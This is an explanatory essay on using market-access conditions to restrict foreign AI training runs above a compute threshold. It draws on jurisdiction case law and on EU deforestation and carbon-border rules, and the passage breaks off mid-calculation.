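# Market-access conditions as indirect regulation of AI training abroad

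## Market-access conditions and the problem of training abroad

A market-access condition is a rule that lets a product or service into a market only if a stated requirement is met. Many of these rules concern the product itself, such as a ban on lead paint in toys. Others concern how the manufacturer made the product, often in another country. Trade lawyers call these rules about process and production methods, or PPMs, and they include the European Union's rules on deforestation and carbon. Joanne Scott, a scholar of EU law, calls the broader technique "territorial extension": a link with the regulating state's territory triggers a law that takes account of conduct abroad.

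Market-access conditions matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because a government that wants to prevent dangerous AI development can act directly only at home. A developer can do the work in another country and then sell the result back. Even if the government cannot stop the work, it can still keep the result out of its market.

### Training runs, weights and access

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and fairly ordinary software that does arithmetic with them. The training run is the computation that produces the weights, which start out close to random. Computers take in text in fragments called tokens, compare the model's guess at each next token with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the guess. They do this over trillions of tokens. Further training then turns the raw model into one that answers questions or carries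 out tasks.

Regulators and researchers usually measure a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common approximation for language models is

FLOP ≈ 6 × (weights in use for each token) × (tokens processed).

A model that uses 2 trillion weights on each token and trains on 250 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. The developer knows both inputs, but outsiders generally do not. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often keep their training compute proprietary, so public figures tend to be estimates. The research institute Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since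 2020. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a frontier model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Training runs of this size need a data centre that is hard to hide. The largest one that Epoch AI tracks has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40 percent of that in practice. On those assumptions, the whole site would take about four months to perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and this one would be well under that limit.

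A training run produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Developers give customers access in two main ways. Through an application programming interface (API), the customer sends a request over the internet to machines the developer controls and gets back only the answer; the weights stay where they are, possibly in another country. With downloadable weights, the customer gets a copy of the file. A state can cut off an API later, but it has no practical way to recall every copy of a file. Using data up to 2024, Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* counted almost half of large models as downloadable, though most of those took 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP to train, at least a thousand times less than the runs at issue here.

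### Making rules and enforcing them

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, or legal authority, into three parts because different limits apply to each. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the division used in the American Law Institute's current restatement of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for people, property or conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law to someone, chiefly through courts, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. A parliament can pass a statute about conduct in another country, but the state's authority to send officers there to enforce it is more tightly limited.

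The classic authority on jurisdiction over acts abroad is the Lotus case of 1927. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish Boz-Kourt on the high seas, and eight Turks died. A court in Istanbul sentenced Lieutenant Demons, a French officer of the Lotus, to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey could not try him unless a rule of international law allowed it. The Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed. Its judgment, reproduced by WorldCourts, held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Within its own territory, however, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws and courts to acts committed abroad, so long as no rule prohibits this. Turkey had acted within its own territory because Demons was already there when it tried him.

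Serdy (2026) writes that the judgment that gave states this freedom to make rules now meets near-universal disapproval. The American restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, not just the absence of a prohibition. Territory normally provides that connection. Conduct abroad can also provide it if it has a substantial effect at home, according to the sections excerpted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*. Ryngaert objects that some territorial links are too weak to count, and doubts that clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account is enough to bring the parties under American law.

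The limit on enforcement has weakened much less. Even if a state has a sound legal basis for a rule about a foreign training run, its inspectors may not enter the foreign data centre, read the logs or switch off the power unless the government there consents. Its courts can fine the developer, but they can collect only from the developer's assets within their jurisdiction, or elsewhere if a foreign court agrees to help.

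### State A, State B and model M

The example used throughout is hypothetical. State A halts every training run above 10^27 FLOP on its territory. Data-centre operators must report large runs in advance, and A's inspectors can order a shutdown. Developer D, a company of State B, had planned a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in A. State B has no limit, so D moves the run there, completes it, and offers the model, M, to customers in A. D's run is a "barred run", meaning one that A would have halted on its own territory.

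D's nationality matters to the example because states may regulate their own nationals abroad. If D were a company of A, A could forbid it to train above the limit anywhere. Because D is a foreign company training on foreign soil, A cannot do this.

No law in force is as strict as State A's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (*Beyond Training*, 2026), but the developer then faces additional obligations, not a halt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats 10^26 as the usual line for extra scrutiny. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 comes closer. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would pause development of the most advanced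 systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before deployment. The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence is based on ability. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. State A uses a compute limit instead because an inspector can apply it before the run starts, when there is no model to test.

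### The parts of a condition

Suppose A now adds a market-access condition to its domestic halt. A's legislators have to decide what event triggers the condition, what it requires, what evidence D must supply, and what happens if D fails.

A market-access condition applies to a developer only once the developer offers its model to customers in the regulating jurisdiction, whether by selling API access, licensing the weights to a local cloud company or publishing them for download there.

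The requirement is that no run above 10^27 FLOP contributed to M, wherever the run took place. The word "contributed" matters because D could use M's answers to train a much smaller model, a method known as distillation, and present that model at the border with a truthful compute figure below the threshold. D could also split the work. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier ability below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute when the model answers than would otherwise be optimal. If A's requirement counts the compute used to train a model and all the models it derives from, it covers much of this, but not the last technique, which involves no extra training.

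A asks D for the compute total, the data-centre logs behind it and a report from an outside auditor. D has to prove compliance, and missing records count as failure. A has good reason to put the burden of proof on D, because if A had to prove a violation, D could avoid being found in breach by disclosing nothing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying that reported compute is accurate, or that a developer has disclosed all the relevant runs.

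If a developer fails to meet a country's market-access conditions, nobody may sell, host or commercially use its model there. The country penalizes whichever parties it can reach, such as the developer's local subsidiary, the cloud company or the business customer.

Only one of the four parts, the requirement, concerns B, while the other three concern A's own territory or procedures. A can apply the requirement without sending anyone to B, although an auditor who visits D's data centre needs D's cooperation and must comply with B's law.

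The European Parliament has asked for a copyright rule with the same structure. Its resolution of 10 March 2026 passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU calls for fair pay for creators* (2026). As proposed in the Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), any generative model placed on the EU market or made available there would have to be trained in compliance with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. Models that did not comply would be excluded from the market. The Parliament also wants courts to presume that a developer used protected works if it has not met the transparency duties, though the developer could try to prove otherwise. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) calls the proposal a functional substitute for extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning a claim to apply EU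 law abroad with no triggering link to EU territory.

The European Parliament's resolution is not law and does not bind the European Commission, which would have to propose the legislation. The Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) answers many of the Parliament's requests paragraph by paragraph and restates providers' existing duty to have a copyright policy, but it does not respond to the market ban in paragraph 16.

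### Four grounds for refusing M

A could keep M out for different reasons, which might look identical to D. A might object to what M can do, such as help someone build a weapon. It might object to where M comes from and impose an origin ban, which excludes everything from State B or everything D makes. It might object to how D made M and impose the process condition just described. Or it might object to something else D does and refuse D's products until D stops.

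Applying the conditions to other models shows how they differ. In the table, developers E, F and G are all foreign, State C has no compute limit either, and A sets its capability limit just below what M can do. The origin ban covers models trained in B, and the rule about makers excludes every product of a developer that has carried out a barred run.

| Model offered in A | Capability limit | Ban on models from B | Limit on the run | Ban on makers of barred runs |
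|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: D's run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in B, highly capable | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| E's run of 5 × 10^26 in C, as capable as M | Refused | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| F's run of 5 × 10^26 in B, modest ability | Admitted | Refused | Admitted | Admitted |
| G's run of 3 × 10^27 in C, modest ability | Admitted | Admitted | Refused | Refused |
| D's run of 5 × 10^26 in A, modest ability | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Refused |

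A capability limit restricts training only incidentally. It would exclude the same models as a process condition if nobody could build a model as strong as M without exceeding 10^27 FLOP, but E's model is a counterexample, and the techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos describe make such cases likely. This gap between capability and compute is a defect for someone who worries about the training run itself, though not for someone who worries only about what customers in A could do with a model. A developer can satisfy a capability limit by training a huge model and selling a weakened version.

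The origin ban does worse because D can escape it by repeating the same run in State C, while F remains excluded from A's market despite having done nothing that A forbids at home. The ban mainly puts pressure on B's government, and only if A offers to lift it once B adopts its own limit.

So two of the grounds reach the training. Under the process condition, D can get its model into A only by changing the training run. The rule about makers goes further, since D would lose its sales of a small, lawful model because of what it did in B, even if it never offered M in A. But the connection between the model refused and the reason for refusing it is weaker, because D's small model might be no different from one that F could sell freely.

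Even a process condition takes effect only after training, whereas a halt at home stops a run before the weights exist. By the time A refuses M, the four-month run in B is over, any accident it could cause could already have happened, and D has weights that it can sell in other countries or use internally. Controls on supplies would take effect earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme, but that works only for states that control the chips. A state with customers but no chip industry can still refuse market access, and it can announce this in advance. If D knows before it books the data centre that it could lose A's customers, does that give A any influence over the run in B?

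## Whether a condition on entry counts as extraterritorial law

If D cancels its training run for fear of losing A's customers, A has changed what happens in a data centre in B. B's government could complain that A is making law for B's territory. A could answer that it has only decided what people may sell in A. Courts and scholars have considered the same dispute over fish, aircraft, pork and railway wheels, and they usually begin by asking what brings the foreign party under the rule.

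### Territorial extension and its neighbours

Joanne Scott distinguished extraterritoriality from territorial extension in a 2014 article, "Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law". Under her definition, a measure is extraterritorial if it places duties on people who have no relevant link with the territory of the state that made it. A measure involving territorial extension applies only if there is such a link, and the law then requires the authorities to take account of conduct or circumstances abroad when making their decision. Sanchez-Graells (2018) quotes the definition in full in *Territorial extension and case law of the Court of Justice*.

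If A fined anyone in the world who trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, the law would be extraterritorial, because D would owe the fine even if it had never sold anything in A. A could instead use territorial extension and refuse M because its training run exceeded the limit. This rule would apply to D only if it offered M in A, but the official deciding whether to admit M would have to find out what happened in B.

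The Brussels effect, a term the law professor Anu Bradford introduced in 2012, does not require a law to refer to foreign conduct. If A required every chatbot sold there to refuse requests for help with weapons, D might build the refusals into the version it sells everywhere, because maintaining two versions would cost more. D would then spread A's rule by its own commercial choice. The book containing Scott (2019), *The global reach of EU law*, lists extraterritorial application, territorial extension and the Brussels effect as separate ways EU law operates beyond the EU's borders.

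Governments care what triggers a rule, even when the trigger has little to do with the danger the rule addresses. *Jurisdiction Unbound* (Krisch 2022) describes a dispute over Australia's requirement that ships passing through the Torres Strait, between Australia and Papua New Guinea, take a pilot. After Singapore, the United States and others protested, Australia limited the requirement to ships entering its ports. Only those ships had a territorial link to Australia, although a ship that runs aground in the strait does the same damage wherever it is bound.

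Some triggers are harder to classify. In financial regulation, the EU has added new triggers to the traditional ones of conduct, nationality and presence. EU rules on derivatives, for example, can cover a contract between two foreign firms if it has a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect within the EU. Scott's *The New EU "Extraterritoriality"* (2014) calls such legislation neither self-evidently territorial nor extraterritorial. In judging whether it is lawful, she would give weight to its "safety valves", provisions meant to prevent overreach. If A applied its limit to any foreign training run that might foreseeably endanger people in A, it would be using this newer kind of trigger, and D could no longer avoid the rule by staying out of A's market.

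An extraterritorial law can still be lawful. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists five recognized grounds for regulating conduct abroad, including substantial effects at home. A might argue that an accident during D's training run could do great harm in A, but that harm would not have happened yet, and B might consider it very unlikely. A would also be conceding that it regulates the run. A can avoid both problems by setting a condition on sales instead.

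A law with a territorial trigger is not necessarily lawful either. Sanchez-Graells accepts Scott's categories but doubts that they mark a clear boundary. He thinks territorial extension may amount to illegitimate extraterritoriality when the trigger is slight, the reach is global and the purpose is to spread a norm.

### Judging the model, the firm, the country or the world

Scott also sorts these measures by the scale at which the authorities judge what happens abroad, which can be a transaction, a firm, a country or the whole world. The scale determines what D can do about a refusal.

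In a single transaction, the country asks how the developer trained a model, and the answer decides only whether that model may enter its market. The developer can still sell the model in other countries and offer this one a smaller model from a training run below the limit.

At the level of the firm, A asks how D behaves in general. American bank regulation does something similar. Krisch reports that a foreign bank with a subsidiary in the United States must show the Federal Reserve that its global operations have enough capital. The regulator has a domestic reason to ask, because a parent's collapse can bring down the subsidiary. A's rule about makers of barred runs would exclude D's small model along with M. To justify excluding the small model, A would need a comparable explanation of how D's other runs affect what happens in A.

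A country-level condition depends on B's law. A might refuse M because B has no compute limit, or admit it because B has adopted one equivalent to A's. The EU has long applied a similar test to personal data. Its 1995 directive allowed the European Commission to prohibit transfers to countries without adequate protection. Like an origin ban, such a test puts pressure mainly on B's government, because D cannot satisfy it by changing its own conduct in B.

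At the global level, A considers whether states have agreed on a common limit. It might apply a condition until a treaty takes effect and then withdraw it, regardless of what D or B has done individually.

One law can use several of these scales. When the EU brought airlines into its emissions trading scheme, it charged them flight by flight. The directive also allowed the EU to exempt incoming flights from a country that had taken its own climate measures, and to amend the scheme if countries reached a global agreement.

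Scott also classifies such laws by purpose, including preventing circumvention and encouraging other countries to adopt similar norms. A's rule against M clearly serves the first purpose, because D moved its run to B to escape the halt. A rule that makes entry depend on B's legislation is closer to the second and, according to Sanchez-Graells's account, to the doubtful boundary.

### The argument from entry

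The case for saying that A does not govern B's territory has four steps:

1. A state controls entry to its own market.
2. A condition on entry binds only those who seek entry.
3. A foreign producer who dislikes the condition remains free to sell elsewhere.
4. The condition therefore commands no conduct abroad.

If the argument is sound, A's authority over sales in A is enough, so A does not have to show authority over the training run.

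### Control over entry

The International Court of Justice considered a much harsher refusal of trade in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent in 1983 and imposed a general trade embargo in May 1985. Nicaragua argued that together these measures amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs.

The court held that intervention is unlawful when a state uses coercion over matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political or economic system. But it did not find that the American economic measures breached that principle. In the court's view, a state does not have to trade with another for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it.

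If a total embargo does not breach the customary rule, it is hard to see how refusing one model could. But the exception for treaties matters, because the court found that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation between the United States and Nicaragua. Most states have since made far more extensive promises about trade, above all in the World Trade Organization, so A can restrict entry only as far as those promises allow.

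The judgment gives less support to the other steps. The court dealt with the economic measures very briefly, and the United States had not made entry depend on how Nicaraguan farmers grew sugar. Nobody asked the court whether a state may use access to its market to regulate private producers abroad. B could also argue that its computing policy is a matter it may decide freely. That argument would be weak if A refused only M, and somewhat stronger if A kept out every model from B until B changed its law.

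### Who seeks entry

In C-366/10, the leading case on a condition that covers conduct abroad, American airlines and their trade association challenged the EU's emissions scheme. From 2012, a directive required airlines to surrender allowances for the carbon dioxide from every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport. The calculation covered the whole flight, including the parts over the high seas and other countries. An airline that surrendered too few allowances faced a penalty of 100 euros for each tonne not covered and could eventually be banned from operating in the EU.

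The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive in December 2011. It reasoned that the scheme applied to an airline only when its aircraft was physically in a member state and so subject to the EU's unlimited jurisdiction. The airlines had made a commercial choice to fly to Europe, and the court held that the EU could allow a commercial activity on its territory only if operators met its environmental criteria, even though some of the pollution arose elsewhere.

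This comes close to officially endorsing the argument from entry, but it came from the EU's own court. The court also applied a lenient standard, asking only whether the EU legislature had made a manifest error about customary international law. Another country's judges, or an international tribunal, might review the question more strictly.

Ryngaert (2015), in *Whither Territoriality*, objects that in cases like this territory is only a nominal basis for jurisdiction. In his view, the EU wants to change conduct around the world and uses the landing as a convenient occasion to do so. He calls the result quasi-universal jurisdiction, because an operator with worldwide business will almost certainly have some contact with EU territory. The EU's rule then displaces the rules of countries with an equal or better claim to regulate, such as those the aircraft spends most of its journey flying over.

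In one way, A's link with D's run is weaker than the EU's link with a flight to Europe. Part of each flight takes place in European airspace, but no part of the run takes place in A, and the run is over before anyone offers M there. Fishing cases are closer in timing, because the fishing is over by the time the catch reaches port. Krisch cites a 1992 judgment in which the same EU court held that EU law did not govern foreign vessels while they fished on the high seas. But once such a vessel called at an EU port, the authorities could punish illegal fishing and confiscate the catch.

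In a later case, C-592/14 (2016), the court clarified how a finished act abroad can matter. The EU bans the sale of cosmetics whose makers have tested them or their ingredients on animals to meet EU safety rules. Several companies had done animal tests outside the EU to satisfy Chinese or Japanese law, and their trade association asked whether they could sell the products in Britain, then a member state. The court held that the place of testing was irrelevant. The ban applied if a company used the results to show that its product was safe for the EU market, but having done the tests for another market was not enough by itself to trigger it. In *The Court of Justice of the European Union as a Transnational Actor*, Hadjiyianni (2019) examines this case alongside the airlines' case.

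By analogy, A can object to M because anyone who sells it there is charging customers for the use of weights that the barred training run produced. D's small model does not rely on that run unless D used M to train it, so the ban on makers needs some other justification.

Ryngaert partly answers his own objection by noting that some measures protect global public goods after negotiations have failed, as talks on aviation emissions had at the UN's civil aviation agency, the ICAO. A state that acts then may be acting on behalf of the international community. European law also tends to defer to foreign law that offers equivalent protection, and sometimes adopts the foreign country's own definition of illegality, as its timber rules did. On Sanchez-Graells's reading, Scott is also untroubled by very wide extensions when states have already agreed that the goal is important.

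These replies help A less than they helped the EU. States had agreed to cut greenhouse gas emissions in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but they have made no comparable agreement to limit training runs. The closest agreement A could cite is probably the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm but set no limit on compute. A can offer to recognize an equivalent limit if B adopts one, but it cannot claim to be merely enforcing B's law, because B has no such limit.

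A could instead justify the condition as protecting its own community. Marzal (2023), in *The Territorial Reach of European Union Law*, criticizes justifying the reach of EU law by global values. He finds another approach in some of the case law, where the court treats the EU as a bounded community with its own social relations to protect. Scott asks in the subtitle of a 2019 chapter whether complicity is "the new effects", which suggests a related justification. A could say that its customers' payments would help D recover the cost of a run that A considers intolerable, and that A will not let its market contribute. A would not need to claim to act for the world, but it would need to explain why buying M makes its citizens complicit in the run. This is easier to explain if customers in A were part of D's business plan from the start.

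### Freedom to sell elsewhere

Ryngaert writes that, in economic terms, the airlines "hardly have the choice" to avoid a market as important as the EU. Krisch argues more generally that companies must submit to a much wider jurisdiction to gain access to a territory or market. If D would go bankrupt without A's customers, being free to sell elsewhere gives it little real choice.

The usual reply is that a hard choice is still legally a choice. An airline that avoided European airports needed no European allowances. Likewise, if D stays out of A, it owes no fine, and A has no judgment to enforce against it. D loses revenue from A's customers, but it never had a right to sell to them.

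Treating strong economic pressure as a command would also have odd results. The same statute would be territorial if Luxembourg passed it and extraterritorial if the United States did, and its category could change as a country's economy grew. Ordinary product rules would be suspect too, since the threat of losing the American market may put as much pressure on a carmaker to pass a crash test as to follow a rule about its factories.

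Krisch accepts that size matters but draws a different conclusion. He argues that territorial links are now so easy to find that the law of jurisdiction hardly constrains the major economies, whose reach depends largely on whom they can control in practice. He sees this as global governance by a few powerful states and calls for ways to hold them accountable to the people affected. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024) looks for a legal limit in self-determination, the right of a people to govern itself. Both criticisms could apply to A even if it had not ordered D to do anything. People in B may have voted for a government that welcomes large training runs, and they have no vote in A.

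D's freedom also depends on whether it can serve A separately. If the condition applies only to the transaction, D can train a smaller model for A and sell M elsewhere. That may be expensive, and D may have needed revenue from A to pay for the large run, but A's law does not prevent it. Under the ban on makers, D cannot divide its business this way. It must give up either barred runs everywhere or the market in A, so the condition works much more like a prohibition whose penalty is the loss of a market.

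The aftermath of the airlines' case suggests that regulators cannot always enforce conditions on entry, even to a large market. China told its airlines not to join the scheme without government approval. In 2012 the US Congress passed a law allowing the secretary of transportation to prohibit American airlines from taking part. That November, before airlines had to surrender their first allowances for intercontinental flights, the European Commission proposed suspending the obligation for flights to and from countries outside Europe. The EU adopted the suspension in 2013 and later extended it, while flights within Europe stayed in the scheme.

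The EU won in court but still had to retreat, because foreign governments could make it illegal for their airlines to comply. B could likewise make it a crime to give A the data-centre logs. D could then comply with both countries' laws only by leaving A's market. Ryngaert notes that regulators do not necessarily accept a foreign legal prohibition as an excuse. Under A's burden of proof, the missing logs would count as a failure.

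### Refusing a product and commanding conduct

D's freedom to stay out of A's market does not mean that A is regulating only sales, because the requirement concerns a training run in B and A intends it to influence such runs. Two American cases show why courts may still treat such a rule as domestic.

*TianRui v. International Trade Commission* (2011) concerned cast steel railway wheels. The American manufacturer Amsted had licensed its secret process for making them to foundries in China. TianRui, a Chinese company, failed to obtain a licence and then hired nine employees from one of the licensed foundries. The commission, a US trade agency, found that TianRui had used them to obtain the secrets, and excluded the wheels from the United States under a statute against unfair methods of competition in importing. All the misappropriation had taken place in China.

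American courts presume that Congress legislates only for conduct within the United States unless it indicates otherwise. (*Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* quotes Scott as saying that EU law has no such presumption.) TianRui relied on the American presumption and lost. The majority of the appeals court held that the statute was about importation, which inherently crosses a border. The commission had considered the conduct in China only to decide whether imports were unfair and harmed an American industry, and it had not tried to police trade secrets in China generally.

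The case closely resembles M's. In both, the objectionable conduct was over before the product reached the border, and inspecting the product would not reveal it. A could also point to a similar injury at home, since developers in A that obey the compute limit would lose sales to M. But the court saw no conflict with Chinese law, which also protected trade secrets, whereas D's training run was legal in B. The court was also interpreting an American statute, and did not decide how far international law would have let Congress go.

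*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned farming practices that were legal where they took place. In 2018 California's voters approved a ban on selling pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork from other states, so most of the farms affected were outside it. The producers argued that the US Constitution bars a state from passing a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states.

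The Supreme Court rejected that rule unanimously, though the justices divided 5 to 4 over whether the producers could continue their case on other grounds. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that many state laws affect conduct elsewhere, and that companies that choose to sell in several states must normally obey the laws of each. He distinguished an earlier decision because it concerned a law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. Scott draws a similar line between extraterritoriality and territorial extension.

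The case is limited as authority for A because California and Iowa belong to one country. Congress can override California's rule, and people in Iowa elect members of Congress. D and the people of B have no such legislature to which they can appeal against A. But A can still use the case's reasoning that a ban on sales can have large, intended effects on production elsewhere without directly regulating it.

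Judges in both cases worried about how far this reasoning could extend. Judge Moore, dissenting in *TianRui*, asked whether the commission could also exclude goods because foreign workers had not received the American minimum wage or overtime pay. In *Ross*, Justice Kavanaugh imagined states banning fruit picked by immigrants without legal status, or goods from companies that paid for their employees' abortions or from companies that did not.

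A could exclude some of these cases by requiring a close connection between the product and the conduct, as the EU court did for cosmetics. That would rule out the abortion example, which concerns the employer rather than the making of the goods, but not the fruit or the wages. If the argument from entry works for compute, it also works for many other things that one country dislikes about production in another, and other countries can use it too. For example, B could refuse to admit any model whose developer had let A's auditors into a data centre. Developers would then have to choose between the two markets, although neither state had ordered them to do anything abroad.

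## How deforestation, carbon and forced-labour rules judge foreign production

State A could copy parts of its condition from laws that already judge how foreign producers make goods. Three of the most developed are the EU's Deforestation Regulation, the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) and the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. Under each, officials have to decide what happened on a farm or in a factory they usually cannot inspect.

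### The Deforestation Regulation

The EU's Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them, such as chocolate and furniture. A company may sell these goods in the EU only if they are deforestation-free, were produced in compliance with the law of the country of origin, and are covered by a due diligence statement. If a farmer cleared forest to grow cocoa, the cocoa fails even if his own government permitted the clearing, much as M fails in A although its training run was legal in B.

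A product counts as "deforestation-free" only if nobody converted forest on the land it came from to farming after 31 December 2020. The regulation defines forest as an area of more than half a hectare with trees over five metres tall and canopy cover of more than 10%. EU lawmakers chose a cut-off date more than two years before they adopted the regulation, so landowners gained nothing by clearing forest while the legislation was under discussion.

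An importer of cocoa beans then works through these steps:

1. It collects the coordinates of every plot where the beans grew. A single point is enough for a plot of up to four hectares, while a larger plot needs an outline.
2. It compares the plots with satellite images and other evidence, and assesses the risk that the beans break the rules.
3. If the risk is more than negligible, it must reduce it, for example by ordering an audit. If it cannot, it may not import the beans.
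4. It files a due diligence statement in an EU database, taking legal responsibility for the result, and gives customs the reference number.

Deforestation on any listed plot disqualifies everything from that plot. The importer also may not mix traceable beans with beans of unknown origin and then sell an amount equal to the traceable beans as compliant.

The European Commission sorts countries into low, standard and high risk. In its first list, in May 2025, it classed only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as high risk. Each year, national authorities must check at least 1 percent of the companies importing from low-risk countries, 3 percent for standard-risk countries and 9 percent for high-risk ones. Companies importing from low-risk countries can skip the risk assessment but generally still need the coordinates of the plot where the goods were produced. A country's class therefore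 affects how closely officials check imports, but whether the goods may enter still depends on the plot.

The EU's deforestation regulation does not apply to companies yet. Large and medium companies were originally due to comply from 30 December 2024, but the EU postponed that by a year after trading partners and companies complained that they were not ready. In September 2025 the Commission warned that its database might not be able to handle the expected number of due diligence statements. That December the EU moved the date to 30 December 2026, and to 30 June 2027 for most micro and small companies.

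The second postponement came with simplifications. Now only the company that first places a product on the EU market files a statement, instead of every larger company along the supply chain. Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries who sell directly on the EU market can file a single simplified declaration and give a postal address in place of coordinates. Lawmakers also removed books and other printed products from the law's scope.

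The Commission reviewed the law again in May 2026. According to 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026*, a company post, the review kept the December start date and the changes cut compliance costs by 75 percent. In July the Commission adopted further measures on which products the law covers (EUbusiness, *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation*, 2026). In October, Bambridge-Sutton still thought it natural to wonder about another delay (*The EUDR is on the horizon*, 2026), noting strong opposition from the United States but support from most of the industry, including the chocolate makers Barry Callebaut and Ferrero. At the end of that month the start date was still 30 December, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026).

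### The carbon border adjustment

EU steelmakers need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a matching charge on imports so that production does not move to countries where emitting is free. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* requires importers to surrender one certificate for each tonne of "embedded emissions", the greenhouse gases released in making the goods. For steel, only direct emissions currently count, not those from generating the electricity a mill uses.

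The calculation includes emissions from earlier stages of the supply chain. If a mill buys iron from another plant, it adds that plant's emissions for each tonne of iron it uses. A's rule similarly counts the compute used to produce every model from which M derives.

An importer can use actual emissions if an accredited verifier has confirmed them, normally after visiting the plant. Otherwise it must use a default value, which the European Parliament and Council of the EU set at the exporting country's average emissions for the product plus a mark-up. If the country has no reliable data, the default is the average for the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne.

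The preamble to the default-values regulation, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621*, explains the mark-up. If a default were lower than a plant's real emissions, the importer would choose the default, and the dirtiest plants would gain by not reporting their emissions. For the same reason, the Commission assigns materials whose country of origin is unknown the default of the country with the highest emissions.

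For most goods, the mark-up on CBAM default values is 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent in 2028, according to EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*. The Commission phased it in partly because there may be too few verifiers at first. For fertilisers it chose only 1 percent to limit price rises, according to S&P Global's *Fertilizer goods gain lower markups to default values, to curb price increases* (2025). The Commission therefore considers domestic buyers' costs even when it sets a default meant to be punitive.

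The importer can also deduct a carbon price that the producer paid abroad. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the rules recognize carbon pricing systems in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries. The importer can deduct only what the producer actually paid after free allowances, refunds and other compensation, and an independent certifier must confirm the amount. An importer that uses default emissions can deduct only a default carbon price published by the Commission.

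### A worked example

Suppose an importer brings in 100 tonnes of steel with verified emissions of 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. The embedded emissions are

100 × 2 = 200 tonnes of CO2.

If a certificate costs €75, the importer owes 200 × €75 = €15,000. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives a similar price, €75.36, for the first quarter of 2026.

Suppose the producer also paid €15 a tonne abroad on all 200 tonnes, or €3,000, with no rebate. That equals the price of 40 certificates at €75 each, so the importer surrenders 160 and pays €12,000. If the producer had received free allowances for 90 percent of its emissions, it would have paid only €300, and the deduction would be only 4 certificates.

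So far the example ignores the free allowances that EU steelmakers still receive. Charging importers for every tonne would treat them worse than their EU competitors, so the importer gets a matching deduction, called the free-allocation adjustment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) calculates it as

adjustment = tonnes of goods × benchmark × CBAM factor × correction factor.

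The benchmark is based on relatively efficient EU production. For hot-rolled coil from a blast furnace, the default benchmark is 1.370 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. An importer with verified data would calculate its own figure from each stage of production, but this example uses the default as an approximation. The CBAM factor is the share of the benchmark that the importer can still deduct, which is 97.5 percent in 2026 according to GreenSutra's *CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026*. The correction factor can reduce free allowances across all industries, and the example assumes it is 1.

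For 2026, the adjustment is 100 × 1.370 × 0.975 × 1 = 133.6 tonnes. After the 40 certificates for the foreign carbon price, the importer owes

200 − 133.6 − 40 = 26.4 certificates,

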